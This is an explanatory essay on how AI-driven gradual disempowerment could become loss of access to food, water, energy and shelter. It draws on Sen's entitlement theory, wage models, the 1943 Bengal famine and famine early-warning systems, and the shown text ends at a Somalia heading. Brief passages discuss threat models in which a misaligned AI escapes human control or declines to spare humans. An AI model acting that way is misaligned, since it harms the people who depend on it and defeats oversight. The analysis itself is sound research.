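# Indicators that AI-driven disempowerment is turning into loss of human material security

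## How people obtain food, water and energy, and how AI could weaken their hold on them

Material security means reliable access to enough food, water, energy and shelter to live. In a market economy, most people get this by working for wages and spending them, with some help from property, relatives and the state. Few grow their own food, and fewer still own the wells, pipelines and power stations that supply their homes. AI could weaken their access to these necessities by taking over much of the work they are now paid to do.

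Gradual disempowerment is a wider version of the same worry. It is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. People could lose most of this influence and still have warm homes and plenty of food. The threat to life begins when they can no longer obtain necessities, and a society heading that way would want indicators that detect it early.

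### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position paper, so it offers reasoning and no experiment. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI keeps improving and that firms, governments and individuals keep adopting it. Their argument does not require an abrupt takeover by a system that escapes human control, the scenario that writers on AI risk had more often described.

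They start from the premise that economies and governments generally produce much of what people want, and that two kinds of influence keep them doing so. People exert explicit influence when they vote or choose what to buy. They exert implicit influence because institutions cannot run without them. A firm needs staff who are healthy enough to work. A shop needs customers with money, so it stocks the food they want. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives its leaders some reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content, though political scientists dispute how strong that reason is. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and its importance is hard to judge because no society has ever lived without it.

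AI that can do people's jobs removes the dependence on their work. It also weakens their explicit influence, because people without wages have less to spend and so less power as customers. A group that has lost economic power finds it harder to win political protection, and without that protection it loses more economic power. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps slower, more expensive human staff loses business to a competitor that automates. Each decision to automate can therefore be sensible for whoever makes it.

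The argument depends on whether institutions treat people well because they need them, and the historical evidence for this is mixed. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of people they treated terribly, while many modern states support pensioners who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and their children work and pay taxes, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would treat a whole population without economic value. Nobody has observed that case, so the central claim rests on reasoning about what would happen.

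*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, states that dependence on AI does not by itself produce disempowerment. The loss is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets software run its waterworks but keeps engineers who could take over tomorrow meets neither condition. The paper also allows for people keeping their formal authority after losing effective influence, so checking the constitution or the share register would not establish whether they still have it. It sketches a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but acknowledges that a single number does not show how influence is spread among people.

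### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their living standards but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole may be rich.

A relative loss of income can turn into an absolute one. Suppose, as an invented example, that households receive 60 units of income in an economy that produces 100. The economy then grows to 1,000 while their income grows to 100, so their share falls from 60 per cent to 10. If prices hold, they can buy two-thirds more than before, and their loss is purely relative. If the prices of the things they buy double, their 100 units buy what 50 used to buy, and they are poorer than at the start even though the economy is ten times the size. Whether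 anyone goes hungry still depends on how the 100 units are divided among households.

Three mechanisms in the paper could drive the second outcome:

- **Competition for land, energy and raw materials.** A field can grow wheat or hold a data centre, and a power station can heat homes or run processors. If the operators of AI systems can pay more, the resource goes to them.
- **Supply chains that stop serving people.** Producers follow spending. As household purchases become a smaller part of the whole, factories, ports and hauliers have less reason to handle bread and boilers, and the firms that still do so may have higher costs per item.
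- **Exclusion from economic decisions.** Where AI systems negotiate, invest and set prices at a speed or complexity that people cannot follow, people may lose the ability to bargain for what they need, or even to look after property that is legally theirs.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the short run probably looks very good for the average person, with almost every good and service getting cheaper. He said people might then spend a long period disempowered but comfortable, "enjoying our luxury apartments" while the machine economy grows around them. He places the danger later, after that economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. If he is right, cheap goods in the early years are no evidence that the later years will be safe. This makes his forecast hard to test, so it would be useful to find measures that would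 behave differently in a world where the comfort lasts.

Duvenaud also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small rent (an income from owning things) forever. This is a large concession, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could feed everyone many times over, provided that food prices do not rise along with the economy. People's access to food therefore depends heavily on what their claims can buy, and development economists already have a theory of that.

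### Sen's entitlement approach

The economist Amartya Sen developed the concept of *entitlement*, meaning the things a person can lawfully obtain, to explain famines. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) argues that people can starve even when there is enough food for everyone, because some cannot establish a lawful claim to it. Sen's best-known and most contested example is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which, on his reading, millions died without any large fall in the food supply.

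Osmani (1993) defines three terms in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. A person's *endowment*, $x$, is everything she legally owns, including land, tools, skills, the capacity to work and membership of a community. The *entitlement mapping*, $S(\cdot)$, is the set of rates at which she can turn those resources into goods, such as how much grain a field yields, how much rice a day's wage buys or how much benefit an unemployed person may claim. It also includes limits on trade, such as rationing or a lack of jobs. Her *entitlement set*, $S(x)$, contains every combination of goods and services that she could legally obtain in this way. If no combination includes enough food, she starves unless she receives charity.

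These definitions imply that entitlement can fail in only two ways. Either the endowment shrinks, as when a fisherman loses his boat, or the mapping worsens, as when he keeps his boat but the price of fish falls sharply relative to the price of rice.

Sen lists four sources of entitlement in a private-ownership economy:

- **Trade:** a person owns what she gets by exchanging something of hers with a willing party.
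- **Production:** she owns what she makes with her own resources, or with resources that she hires.
- **Own labour:** she owns her capacity to work, and so whatever she can trade or produce with it.
- **Transfer:** she owns what a legitimate owner willingly gives or leaves to her.

One of his examples covers all four. A man owns a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella. He made the umbrella with his own labour, using bamboo from land he inherited from his father.

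State benefits count as part of entitlement because the recipient has a legal right to them. Osmani even lists "citizenship of a welfare state" among a person's resources. Charity does not count because, although people own what they have been given, they had no right to it beforehand and have no right to further gifts. Sen thought the legal right to benefits explains why rich countries have no famines. In his view, unemployment in Britain and America was high enough when he wrote that there would have been widespread starvation without social security, whatever the average income. If he is right, high average wealth in an economy full of AI would not by itself protect anyone from starvation.

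Vijay Joshi, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1981, thought that Sen had turned famine research in the right direction but that his approach risked being too comprehensive. It covers jobs, wages, prices, taxes and benefits, and someone still has to establish which of them matter most. Sen (1985) accepts this in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, where he says that the approach identifies the crucial variables but leaves it to more specific theories of wages, prices and employment to explain how they move. The approach therefore suggests which indicators to watch but doesn't rank them.

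### One household and its four sources

An imaginary couple with one child rents a city flat. She processes insurance claims and he drives a delivery van, and together they earn 4,000 a month. They also get 100 from savings and 200 in child benefit. Their necessities cost 2,150 a month. Their coverage ratio, which is their total income divided by the cost of necessities, is therefore 2.0. If it fell below 1, their income would no longer cover their necessities.

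The household relies mainly on its own labour, which is also the source that AI would probably affect first. Suppose the insurer automates claims and she loses her job, so that household income drops to 2,300 and the ratio to 1.07. Her endowment of skill, health and time is unchanged, but the mapping has changed because nobody will now pay for that skill. Statistics on education or qualifications would therefore not show this change. The labour share, the part of an economy's income paid to workers, should fall if the same thing happens in many firms and the savings go to shareholders or AI suppliers. But the labour share is an average, and individual workers tend to lose their wages all at once. Sen contrasts farm labourers with share-croppers, who cultivate land in return for part of the crop. When a cyclone ruins some of the harvest, the share-croppers may all work and earn a little less,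 while the farms dismiss some of the labourers, who are left with no income.

Sen points out that a wage labourer makes two exchanges, work for money and then money for food. The second exchange, trade, can fail while employment holds steady. If data centres and their suppliers bid up the price of electricity and land, and the couple's necessities rise to 2,500, their coverage ratio falls to 0.92. Sen describes "boom famines" of this kind, in which an economic expansion enriches one large group, and a group left out of it is outbid for food. The coverage ratio would reflect the price rise, unlike the labour share, but only if statisticians price necessities separately. A general price index could hide the rise, since it might be falling at the time if AI has made films, legal advice and software nearly free.

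This family gets almost nothing from its own production, which is a separate weakness. Sen observes that peasants and share-croppers who grow food are less exposed to a jump in food prices than barbers, weavers and others who must buy it, even when they are no richer. The driver could buy his own van and work for himself, but he might then have to compete with driverless fleets. Most urban households depend on farms, waterworks and power stations that belong to someone else. A family can have an adequate income and still have no water, so indicators also need to cover who owns these supplies, whom the operators serve first in a shortage, and who has decision control, the practical power to set, approve, refuse or reverse operating decisions.

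That leaves transfer. Suppose she claims an unemployment benefit of 600. Income rises to 2,900 and the ratio to 1.16, so the family can cover its costs again, but only because of a rule that a legislature can change. AI could weaken this link by shrinking tax revenue from wages just as claims increase, and by giving politicians less reason to respond to people whose work and taxes they no longer need. This would show up in the responsiveness of public provision, which is how much, how fast and for whom support rises when need rises. The household income share, which is the part of national income that reaches households from all sources after taxes and transfers, could stay level if benefits replaced wages one for one. It would then not show that the family had gone from living on a wage to living on a discretionary transfer, a payment that a government or company can reduce or stop by an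 ordinary decision. Income from an owned claim, meaning property that the household holds, does not depend on such a decision in the same way, but this couple's savings bring in only 100 a month.

### The question

The couple's loss was relative when the insurer dismissed her, because they had less than before but still had enough. It became absolute when prices rose and they no longer had enough, and the benefit then reversed that. A statistician who tracked only wages would have recorded the dismissal but missed both later changes.

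In Sen's terms, a household's disempowerment becomes absolute when no combination of goods in its entitlement set includes enough food, water, energy and shelter. Until then it is relative, however small the set has become compared with everyone else's. Nobody can observe an entitlement set directly, but wages, prices, property records, operating rules and benefit payments provide indirect evidence of it. The question is which changes in this evidence, and for which groups, show that a relative loss is becoming absolute, and whether they show it early enough to act.

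## Does a shrinking human share of the economy lead to want?

An argument that AI will leave people in want by shrinking their share of income needs four premises:

1. AI lowers the share of income that people receive.
2. Output does not grow enough to make up for the smaller share.
3. Necessities do not become cheap enough to make up for it either.
4. Nobody supplies what people then lack.

All four have to hold for the same people at the same time, so one failure is enough to doubt the conclusion.

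### The coverage ratio for a population

The imaginary couple's coverage ratio was their income divided by the cost of their necessities. For a whole population it is

$$C = \frac{sY}{Nbp}$$

where $Y$ is the value of the economy's output, $s$ is the share of it that people receive as income, $N$ is the number of people, $b$ is the basket of food, water, energy and shelter that each of them needs, and $p$ is the price of that basket. The first premise concerns $s$, the second $Y$ and the third $p$. To bring in the fourth, a statistician can calculate $C$ from wages and property income alone, and then again with benefits and gifts included. If the first result is below 1, somebody has to supply $(1-C)Nbp$ to bring people up to the minimum.

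Suppose that output is 100, people receive 80 per cent of it, and necessities for everyone cost 40. $C$ is 80 divided by 40, or 2.0. AI then raises output to 1,000, while the human share falls to 8 per cent. People still receive 80, so $C$ stays at 2.0 if prices don't change. If the cost of necessities then rises from 40 to 60, $C$ falls to 1.33. People are worse off in absolute terms but can still pay for what they need.

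The formula can also be written as $C = s/k$, where $k = Nbp/Y$ is the cost of everyone's necessities as a share of output. In the example, $k$ falls from 40 per cent to 6 per cent. People as a whole run short only if $s$ falls below $k$, and much of the disagreement about AI and hunger is about how small $k$ will become.

But many people can be unable to pay for their necessities even when the average ratio is above 1. Suppose the population in the example is 100 people, so each person's necessities now cost 0.6. Ten shareholders receive 50 of the 80 units of income, and the other ninety people share 30. The shareholders' coverage ratio is 8.3, and the others' is 0.56. Nine people in ten therefore cannot pay for their necessities, although the economy is ten times its former size and the average ratio is 1.33. To detect this, statisticians have to calculate $C$ for each group, using that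 group's own income, basket and prices. Baskets and prices also vary between groups. A family in a cold region needs more fuel, and a villager may pay more for rice than a city worker whose employer subsidises it.

The ninety people are 24 units short, which is 2.4 per cent of output. The economy could easily cover that, so the outcome in this example depends entirely on the fourth premise.

### Who receives the income from AI

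In his interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits return to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, develops this objection. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, which AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, their wages may fall to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. On this view, $s$ could be close to 100 per cent in the end, and the first premise would be false.

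However, it would be false only for humanity as a whole. According to the same notes, a small fraction of people would own the capital, which points strongly towards concentrated economic power. If $s$ rises to 100 per cent in the example and the ten shareholders receive the whole increase, average coverage jumps to 16.7, but the other ninety people still have a ratio of 0.56. A high human share of income is therefore a very poor indicator of whether most people can eat.

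*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger at all. It argues that the convincing versions depend either on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their users do not share, or on a few people gaining power over the rest. It also argues that a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and that if their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn where events were heading and could agree to change course. Its guess, which is not based on a calculation, is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

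Co-authors answered similar objections in the discussion under the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One reply was that competition operates at so many levels that leaders might see the trap and still decide that avoiding it would mean giving up too much. Another was that chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally direct. The second reply is plausible, since governments sometimes pursue policies that most of their ministers privately dislike, but it falls far short of showing that those ministers would let themselves be ruined.

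People with no assets have the same coverage ratio whether the missing income goes to a few shareholders or to machines. Who receives the income does affect the remedy, because voters or courts may be able to make human owners pay taxes but have little power over an AI system that has escaped human control.

### Competition for scarce land and energy

The second premise can hold even if output grows very fast, as it should with AI that can do all human work, because wages can fall at the same time. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), which treats machines as a perfect substitute for workers. If investment can expand everything else that production needs, wages can recover as capital catches up with the extra machine labour. But if something essential, such as land, is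 in fixed supply, the machines make it scarcer, so its owners gain and workers lose.

Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that governments could tax the owners' gain to compensate the workers. A tax on land does little damage to production, because the land is still there afterwards. They end by considering a return to the world Thomas Malthus described, in which population grows until wages barely keep workers alive, but this time the growing population would be machines.

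Matthew Barnett works through the mechanism in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

$L$ is labour, whether human or AI, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $W$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is $aY/L$. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of $m$ while land and technology stay fixed, output grows by a factor of $m^{1-c}$, but the wage falls to $m^{-c}$ times its original level.

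With an illustrative $c$ of 0.1 and a hundredfold increase in labour and capital, output grows 63-fold and wages fall by 37 per cent. The rent on each field also rises 63-fold. The price of bread would rise by much less, since land is only part of its cost, but a worker without land would still earn less and pay more for food. If better technology raises $A$ by about 58 per cent over the same period, her wage ends where it began. The outcome depends on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the scarcity of land, and simulated wage paths include both a long rise and a collapse.

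Epoch AI expects invention to outweigh the downward pressure on wages for many years. Barnett is pessimistic about the period after that because he thinks technological progress must slow as it approaches physical limits. He points out that productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The model doesn't produce these odds. It shows that wages could fall below subsistence, but when that would happen depends on how fast $A$, $L$ and $K$ grow.

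The familiar argument that wages cannot stay below subsistence depends on workers dying and the survivors becoming scarce and better paid. If AI systems can fill the vacancies, the wage could instead fall to whatever it costs to run the AI. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, implies that people could still find useful work, but it sets no lower limit on their pay.

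Low wages do not necessarily lead to want. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to be vastly better off because wages are only one source of income. The three writers run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial reason to favour this optimistic view. Their reasoning is sound for a household with a good portfolio of shares, but a household without one depends on somebody else choosing to pay, which is the fourth premise again.

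### Is survival too cheap to fail?

One objection to the third premise is that keeping people alive costs very little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a forum discussion that feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of GDP. On that estimate, people as a whole could lose 99 per cent of their income and still afford food. He added that the proportion would fall further if AI made the economy much larger.

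A rough calculation supports the 1 per cent figure, but only for calories. World output is somewhat over 110 trillion dollars a year, so 1 per cent of it, divided among 8 billion people, is roughly 140 dollars each, or 38 cents a day. A person needs about 2,000 calories a day, which is about 600 grams of grain and costs 15 cents at a wholesale price of 250 dollars a tonne. That leaves 23 cents for transport, milling and cooking, and nothing for vegetables, milk, clean water, heating or a home. As an estimate of material security, 1 per cent is probably too low by several times. But the objection would still hold at 10 per cent, because $s$ would have to fall a very long way before people as a whole ran short.

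The energy needed to keep people alive is also small. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts a person's needs at about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. That is around 4 per cent of the energy the world now uses, although it counts only the energy a body burns, not the fuel used to grow, transport and cook food. The piece accepts that this is a trivial amount for a very powerful AI but denies that the AI would therefore spare it, since most people don't feed the nearest anthill even though the sugar would cost them almost nothing.

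That analogy is about a misaligned system that controls the world's resources. It is weaker where people remain in charge, because people do feed strangers through charities and welfare states, sometimes on a vast scale. How reliably they do so is an empirical question.

Another participant in Greenblatt's discussion replied that the land and energy that support one person could instead run AI that does more valuable work, so keeping people alive may still be relatively expensive during a transition. Greenblatt answered that the food already exists, and that turning it into energy for AI would be harder than getting energy elsewhere. This is true of harvested grain but less true of next year's crop, because data centre operators can outbid farmers for resources before anyone plants it. Data centres occupy very little land compared with farms, so in the near term they would more likely affect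 food through the cost of energy, fertiliser and water.

Rival uses also weaken Greenblatt's claim that growth makes survival cheaper. The cost of necessities as a share of output, $k$, falls only if their price rises more slowly than output per person. In Barnett's formula, land rents rise in proportion to output, so a basket that was mostly rent would stay at the same percentage of GDP however rich the economy became. Housing in a crowded city is closer to this case than food, which takes a lot of labour and machinery that AI should make cheaper.

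Even then, a small percentage of output would keep everyone alive. The cheap-survival objection shows that a rich economy could afford to support people, but not that anybody would pay to do it. Greenblatt argued that the people in control could cheaply keep everyone else alive, but said that the typical person should not find this reassuring.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

The Bengal famine of 1943 offers a historical test of the last two premises. Bengal was then a province of British India, close to the front in the war with Japan. The famine can show what happens when food prices rise much faster than the earnings of part of a population. It cannot test whether AI would lower people's incomes, because machines had not replaced workers there. Osmani estimates that two to three million people died.

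Sen calculates that the rice available in 1943 from harvests and trade was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent above the level of 1941, a year without famine. After including wheat and adjusting for population growth, he finds about 9 per cent more grain per person than in 1941. He attributes the first rise in prices to a war boom, when the authorities were building on an unprecedented scale and printing money to pay for it. Later, farmers and traders held back the winter harvest because the price of rice had more than doubled within a year, while interest rates in Calcutta were about 7 per cent.

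He took wage data from the log books of a farm and a dairy near Bolpur, a market town in the Birbhum district. He set both the daily wage of an unskilled man and the local price of rice at 100 in December 1941, then divided the wage index by the price index to track how much rice a day's work would buy.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
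| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

In May 1943 a labourer earned 35 per cent more money than before the crisis but could buy less than a quarter as much rice. The last column is like a coverage ratio for one group and one necessity, except that it leaves out the number of days worked. Sen found no solid employment data, so the true loss of income may have been worse.

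Others who had to sell goods or services to eat did no better. By that May, a haircut exchanged for 18 per cent as much rice as in December 1941, milk for 21 per cent and fish for 27 per cent. Fishermen had also lost part of their endowment, because in 1942 the authorities removed boats that could carry more than ten passengers from much of the province so that the Japanese army could not use them if it invaded.

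The pattern of destitution matched these losses. Sen reanalysed a survey of 386 villages and found that 1.3 per cent of peasant and share-cropping families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families and 9.6 per cent of fishermen's. A survey of five badly hit villages in Faridpur found much higher rates, with 52 per cent of labouring families destitute against 18 per cent of peasants and share-croppers. Forty per cent of the labouring families there had been "wiped off". An average for Bengal would have hidden nearly all of these differences between occupations.

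From August 1942 the government and Calcutta's chambers of commerce guaranteed essential food to workers in industry, on the railways, at the port and in public offices. The schemes covered more than a million employees and their dependants. The government considered feeding industrial Calcutta a wartime obligation, and from March 1943 it allowed buying for the city at market prices in the countryside, where the price of rice then rose even faster. Villagers who walked to Calcutta found soup kitchens that all served meals at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. In October, relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies in the city.

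This is decent evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions look after the people they need. The government fed Calcutta's factory hands, whom the war effort needed more urgently than the rural labourers. One case under a colonial government that wasn't accountable to Bengali voters doesn't establish a general rule, but it shows how small the protected group can be.

The figures would also have given some warning. A day's wage had lost more than 60 per cent of its value in rice by November 1942, and a district report of "deaths in streets" came the following June. But the ratio recovered to 75 in February, which might have reassured observers, and nobody published it at the time. Sen reconstructed it decades later. The official prices would have misled people too. From September 1943, price controls made it illegal to quote higher market prices in Calcutta, so the records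 there stop when accurate prices were most useful.

### The dispute over Sen's account

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick rejects most of this explanation in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*. He finds the official Famine Inquiry Commission's account, which centres on a real shortage, more convincing than Sen's. Sen measures general inflation with a workers' cost-of-living index, but Bowbrick objects that the index mostly reflects food prices, so a rise in it cannot show that inflation came first. The index rose no faster in Bengal than elsewhere in India until a cyclone struck in October 1942 and trade between provinces stopped. He also doubts that the wages of a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of rice across a whole province. Cyclone-hit parts of neighbouring Orissa also had famine, without the same inflation.

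The Bolpur prices fit Bowbrick's timing. In mid-September 1942 rice there cost only 14 per cent more than it had nine months earlier. By mid-November, after the cyclone, it cost 121 per cent more. Bolpur is a single market town, and Sen has evidence of earlier inflation elsewhere in Bengal, but the jump is hard to ignore. The supply figures are weak because nobody had data on the stocks of old rice that people carried into 1943. The Commission guessed that these stocks would last about six weeks, while one of its members thought that any real surplus had vanished years before.

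Another critic, Alamgir, argued that annual totals miss a drastic shortage between April and October 1943. Sen replied that only some people faced this shortage, as his theory predicts. He also excluded late imports from the 1943 total and still found 7 per cent more grain per person than in 1941. This adjustment accounts for the imports but not for the missing data on stocks.

In *Sen's Entitlement Approach* (2001), Stephen Devereux criticises the theory more than the figures. He argues that famines are political crises as much as economic ones, and that an analysis built on individuals and their legal property neglects the institutions that decide whose claims count. Wage and price data do not record soldiers seizing a harvest, for example. This seriously limits the coverage ratio, because a family can have enough money for food and still be unable to get it.

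Osmani separates disputes about particular famines from disputes about the entitlement approach. A crop failure that leaves farmers with nothing to eat or sell is also an entitlement failure, so the approach could hold even if Bowbrick is right about Bengal. The evidence on wages, haircuts and destitute fishermen would also stand, since it doesn't depend on the size of the harvest. But Bengal would no longer be proof that millions can starve when food is plentiful. If food really was short, the famine shows which groups go hungry first in a shortage, and is much weaker evidence about an economy that AI has made rich.

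## What makes an indicator a usable warning

The Bolpur wage figures could have given seven months' warning before a district report of deaths in the streets, but nobody published them at the time. A measure that follows a crisis closely can still be useless as a warning. Governments and aid agencies have tried to detect famine early since the 1880s, and their record suggests what any measure of AI's effect on material security would need to be a usable warning.

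### Seven tests

- **Causal link to subsistence.** Analysts can trace the steps from a change in the measure to a household going without food, water, energy or shelter. The price of bread in hours of work has a short link of this kind, and the share price of an AI company has a very long one.
- **Lead time.** The interval between the published signal and the harm is longer than the response takes. If food aid needs four months to arrive, three months' warning is too short.
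- **Publication delay and revision.** The figure appears soon after the events it describes, and later corrections rarely reverse it.
- **False alarms and misses.** Analysts know how often the measure signals danger when no harm follows, and how often harm arrives without a signal.
- **Attribution to AI.** Analysts can separate AI's effect from that of drought, war, inflation or a cut in benefits.
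- **Resistance to manipulation.** The people whom a bad figure would embarrass cannot easily alter, delay or abolish it.
- **A threshold tied to an action.** Somebody has decided in advance which value calls for which response, and who must carry it out.

A government can feed people without knowing whether AI made them poor, but knowing the cause matters more when choosing a lasting remedy. The cause is also very hard to establish. Food insecurity in the United States rose for several years up to 2024, and research has pointed to inflation and the end of pandemic food aid, as Douglas reported in *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* (2026). In addition, 4.7 million people have lost food stamps, the main American food benefit, since a July 2025 law tightened the rules. If hunger rises now, estimating AI's part in it will require comparing workers in automated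 occupations with similar workers who lost the same benefits.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The label depends on which harm is meant. Child malnutrition lags behind a family's loss of access to food, but it often comes before deaths.

Families who run short of food usually protect themselves in stages. First they ration meals or look for extra work, which they can reverse later. Then they sell breeding animals or mortgage land, which keeps them fed for now but makes them poorer for years. When they have nothing left to sell, they depend on aid, and if no aid comes, they become malnourished and some die. Sales of breeding animals are therefore a much earlier sign than deaths.

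Parents tend to eat less so that their children can eat, so indicators that focus on children respond later. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Security in the U.S.*, 5.4 per cent of American households in 2024 had members who at times ate less because they lacked money. Only 0.9 per cent of households with children had a child who ate less for that reason.

Slow publication can turn a coincident indicator into a lagging one. The American food security figures came from a survey that the Census Bureau ran each December, which asked roughly 40,000 households about the previous twelve months. The US Department of Agriculture normally published the results the following September, so a family that skipped meals in January would appear in the statistics 20 months later. That delay is acceptable for evaluating a policy afterwards but far too long for sending help.

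### Why most warnings of a rare harm are wrong

Suppose that many people lose secure access to necessities in 20 of every 1,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. An indicator detects 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other 980 country-years.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
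| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 warnings are right, or about 16 per cent. In general, the chance that a warning is right is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{dh}{dh + f(1-h)}$$

where $h$ is the share of country-years with harm, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. When $h$ is small, $f$ matters far more than $d$. Detecting every case would raise the figure only to 17 per cent, while cutting false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 65.

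A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. The chance of harm is 2 per cent overall, nearly 16 per cent when there is a warning and about 0.2 per cent when there isn't. Suppose that a response costs 10 million and prevents a loss of 100 million whenever the warning is right. Responding to all 116 warnings, 18 of which are right, costs 1,160 million and prevents losses of 1,800 million. If each response cost 20 million, the total would be 2,320 million, more than the losses prevented. Weak warnings therefore justify cheap measures, such as a field survey or a larger grain reserve, but expensive measures need stronger evidence.

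Nobody can yet give a value of $h$ for material deprivation caused by AI, because there is no record of cases to count. If AI made such harm ten times as common as in the example, 69 per cent of the same indicator's warnings would be correct. The reliability of a warning therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world already is, which is what people dispute in debates about AI.

### The Indian Famine Codes

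The Indian Famine Codes, which the British administration drew up in the 1880s, distinguished near-scarcity, scarcity and famine. Scarcity meant three successive years of crop failure, yields of a third to a half of normal, and large numbers of people in distress. Famine also meant food prices above 140 per cent of normal, people leaving home in search of food, and widespread deaths.

These signs appear at very different times. If December 1941 counts as normal, the price of rice in Bolpur passed 140 per cent of its normal level between mid-September and mid-November 1942, at least seven months before the report of deaths in the streets. An official who also waited for migration and deaths would have lost that time. The price threshold would also have been more reliable in February 1943, when the wage ratio briefly recovered but rice was still far above 140 per cent of its old price. However,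 the threshold doesn't account for income. Prices can double without harming people whose pay also doubles, and they can stay level while people lose their jobs.

The codes also tied a declaration of famine to duties of relief. Sen notes that the Bengal government never declared a famine in 1943. A declaration would have obliged it to organise the relief that its code prescribed. If officials have to spend money once a threshold is crossed, they have a reason to overlook the crossing. In a later system in the Turkana district of northern Kenya, staff tracked rainfall, cereal prices, livestock and pasture. The system had a planned response for each of three levels of crisis, so officials could start with a smaller step than declaring a catastrophe.

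### The IPC and its accuracy

The main international standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which dates from 2004. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), an evaluation of its accuracy, reports that donors and agencies use it to direct about $6 billion of aid a year.

In each country, a working group of analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities meets two to four times a year. They compare household surveys on diet, hunger and coping with information on prices, conflict and weather. They then agree privately on how many people in each area belong in each of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. If at least 20 per cent of an area's people are in crisis or worse, the area counts as in crisis, and the guidance calls for urgent action.

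The threshold for famine is much higher and is based on outcomes. In addition to an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition, usually measured in young children, must exceed 30 per cent, and deaths must exceed 2 per 10,000 people per day. In a district of 100,000 people, that is 20 deaths a day, or about 7 per cent of the population in a year. These measures track subsistence as directly as possible but give almost no lead time, because analysts can confirm a famine only after many people have died.

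The evaluation covers nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Working groups placed 46 per cent more areas just below the 20 per cent threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, and fewer than predicted just above it. This suggests that the groups understated the numbers, although aid officials and analysts told the researchers they suspected the groups of inflating them to attract money.

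For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the groups had seen. A simple average of those indicators put 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, but the groups counted 226.9 million. By that measure, the groups missed more than one in five hungry people. Areas near the threshold account for only about 6.5 per cent of the gap, so reluctance to declare a crisis can explain little of it.

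However, a working group may have good reason to depart from the simple average. It may know that an indicator is misleading in its country, or it may be allowing for food aid that is on its way. The researchers still found undercounting when they left out each indicator in turn, so a single bad indicator is an unlikely explanation. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test the effect of expected aid, and the researchers could not rule out that explanation there.

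Groups also undercounted more when their indicators disagreed. Early evidence about AI would probably conflict too, with software and services getting cheaper while rent and electricity rose. A committee might well choose the more reassuring interpretation.

The study tests counts of people who were already hungry. Forecasts are harder to score because relief can prevent the predicted disaster. "If they're correct and effective, they're always wrong," Hope Michelson, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara. The false-alarm rate in the invented example is hard to establish for a real system because some apparent false alarms are correct warnings that led to effective relief.

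### Somalia in 2011

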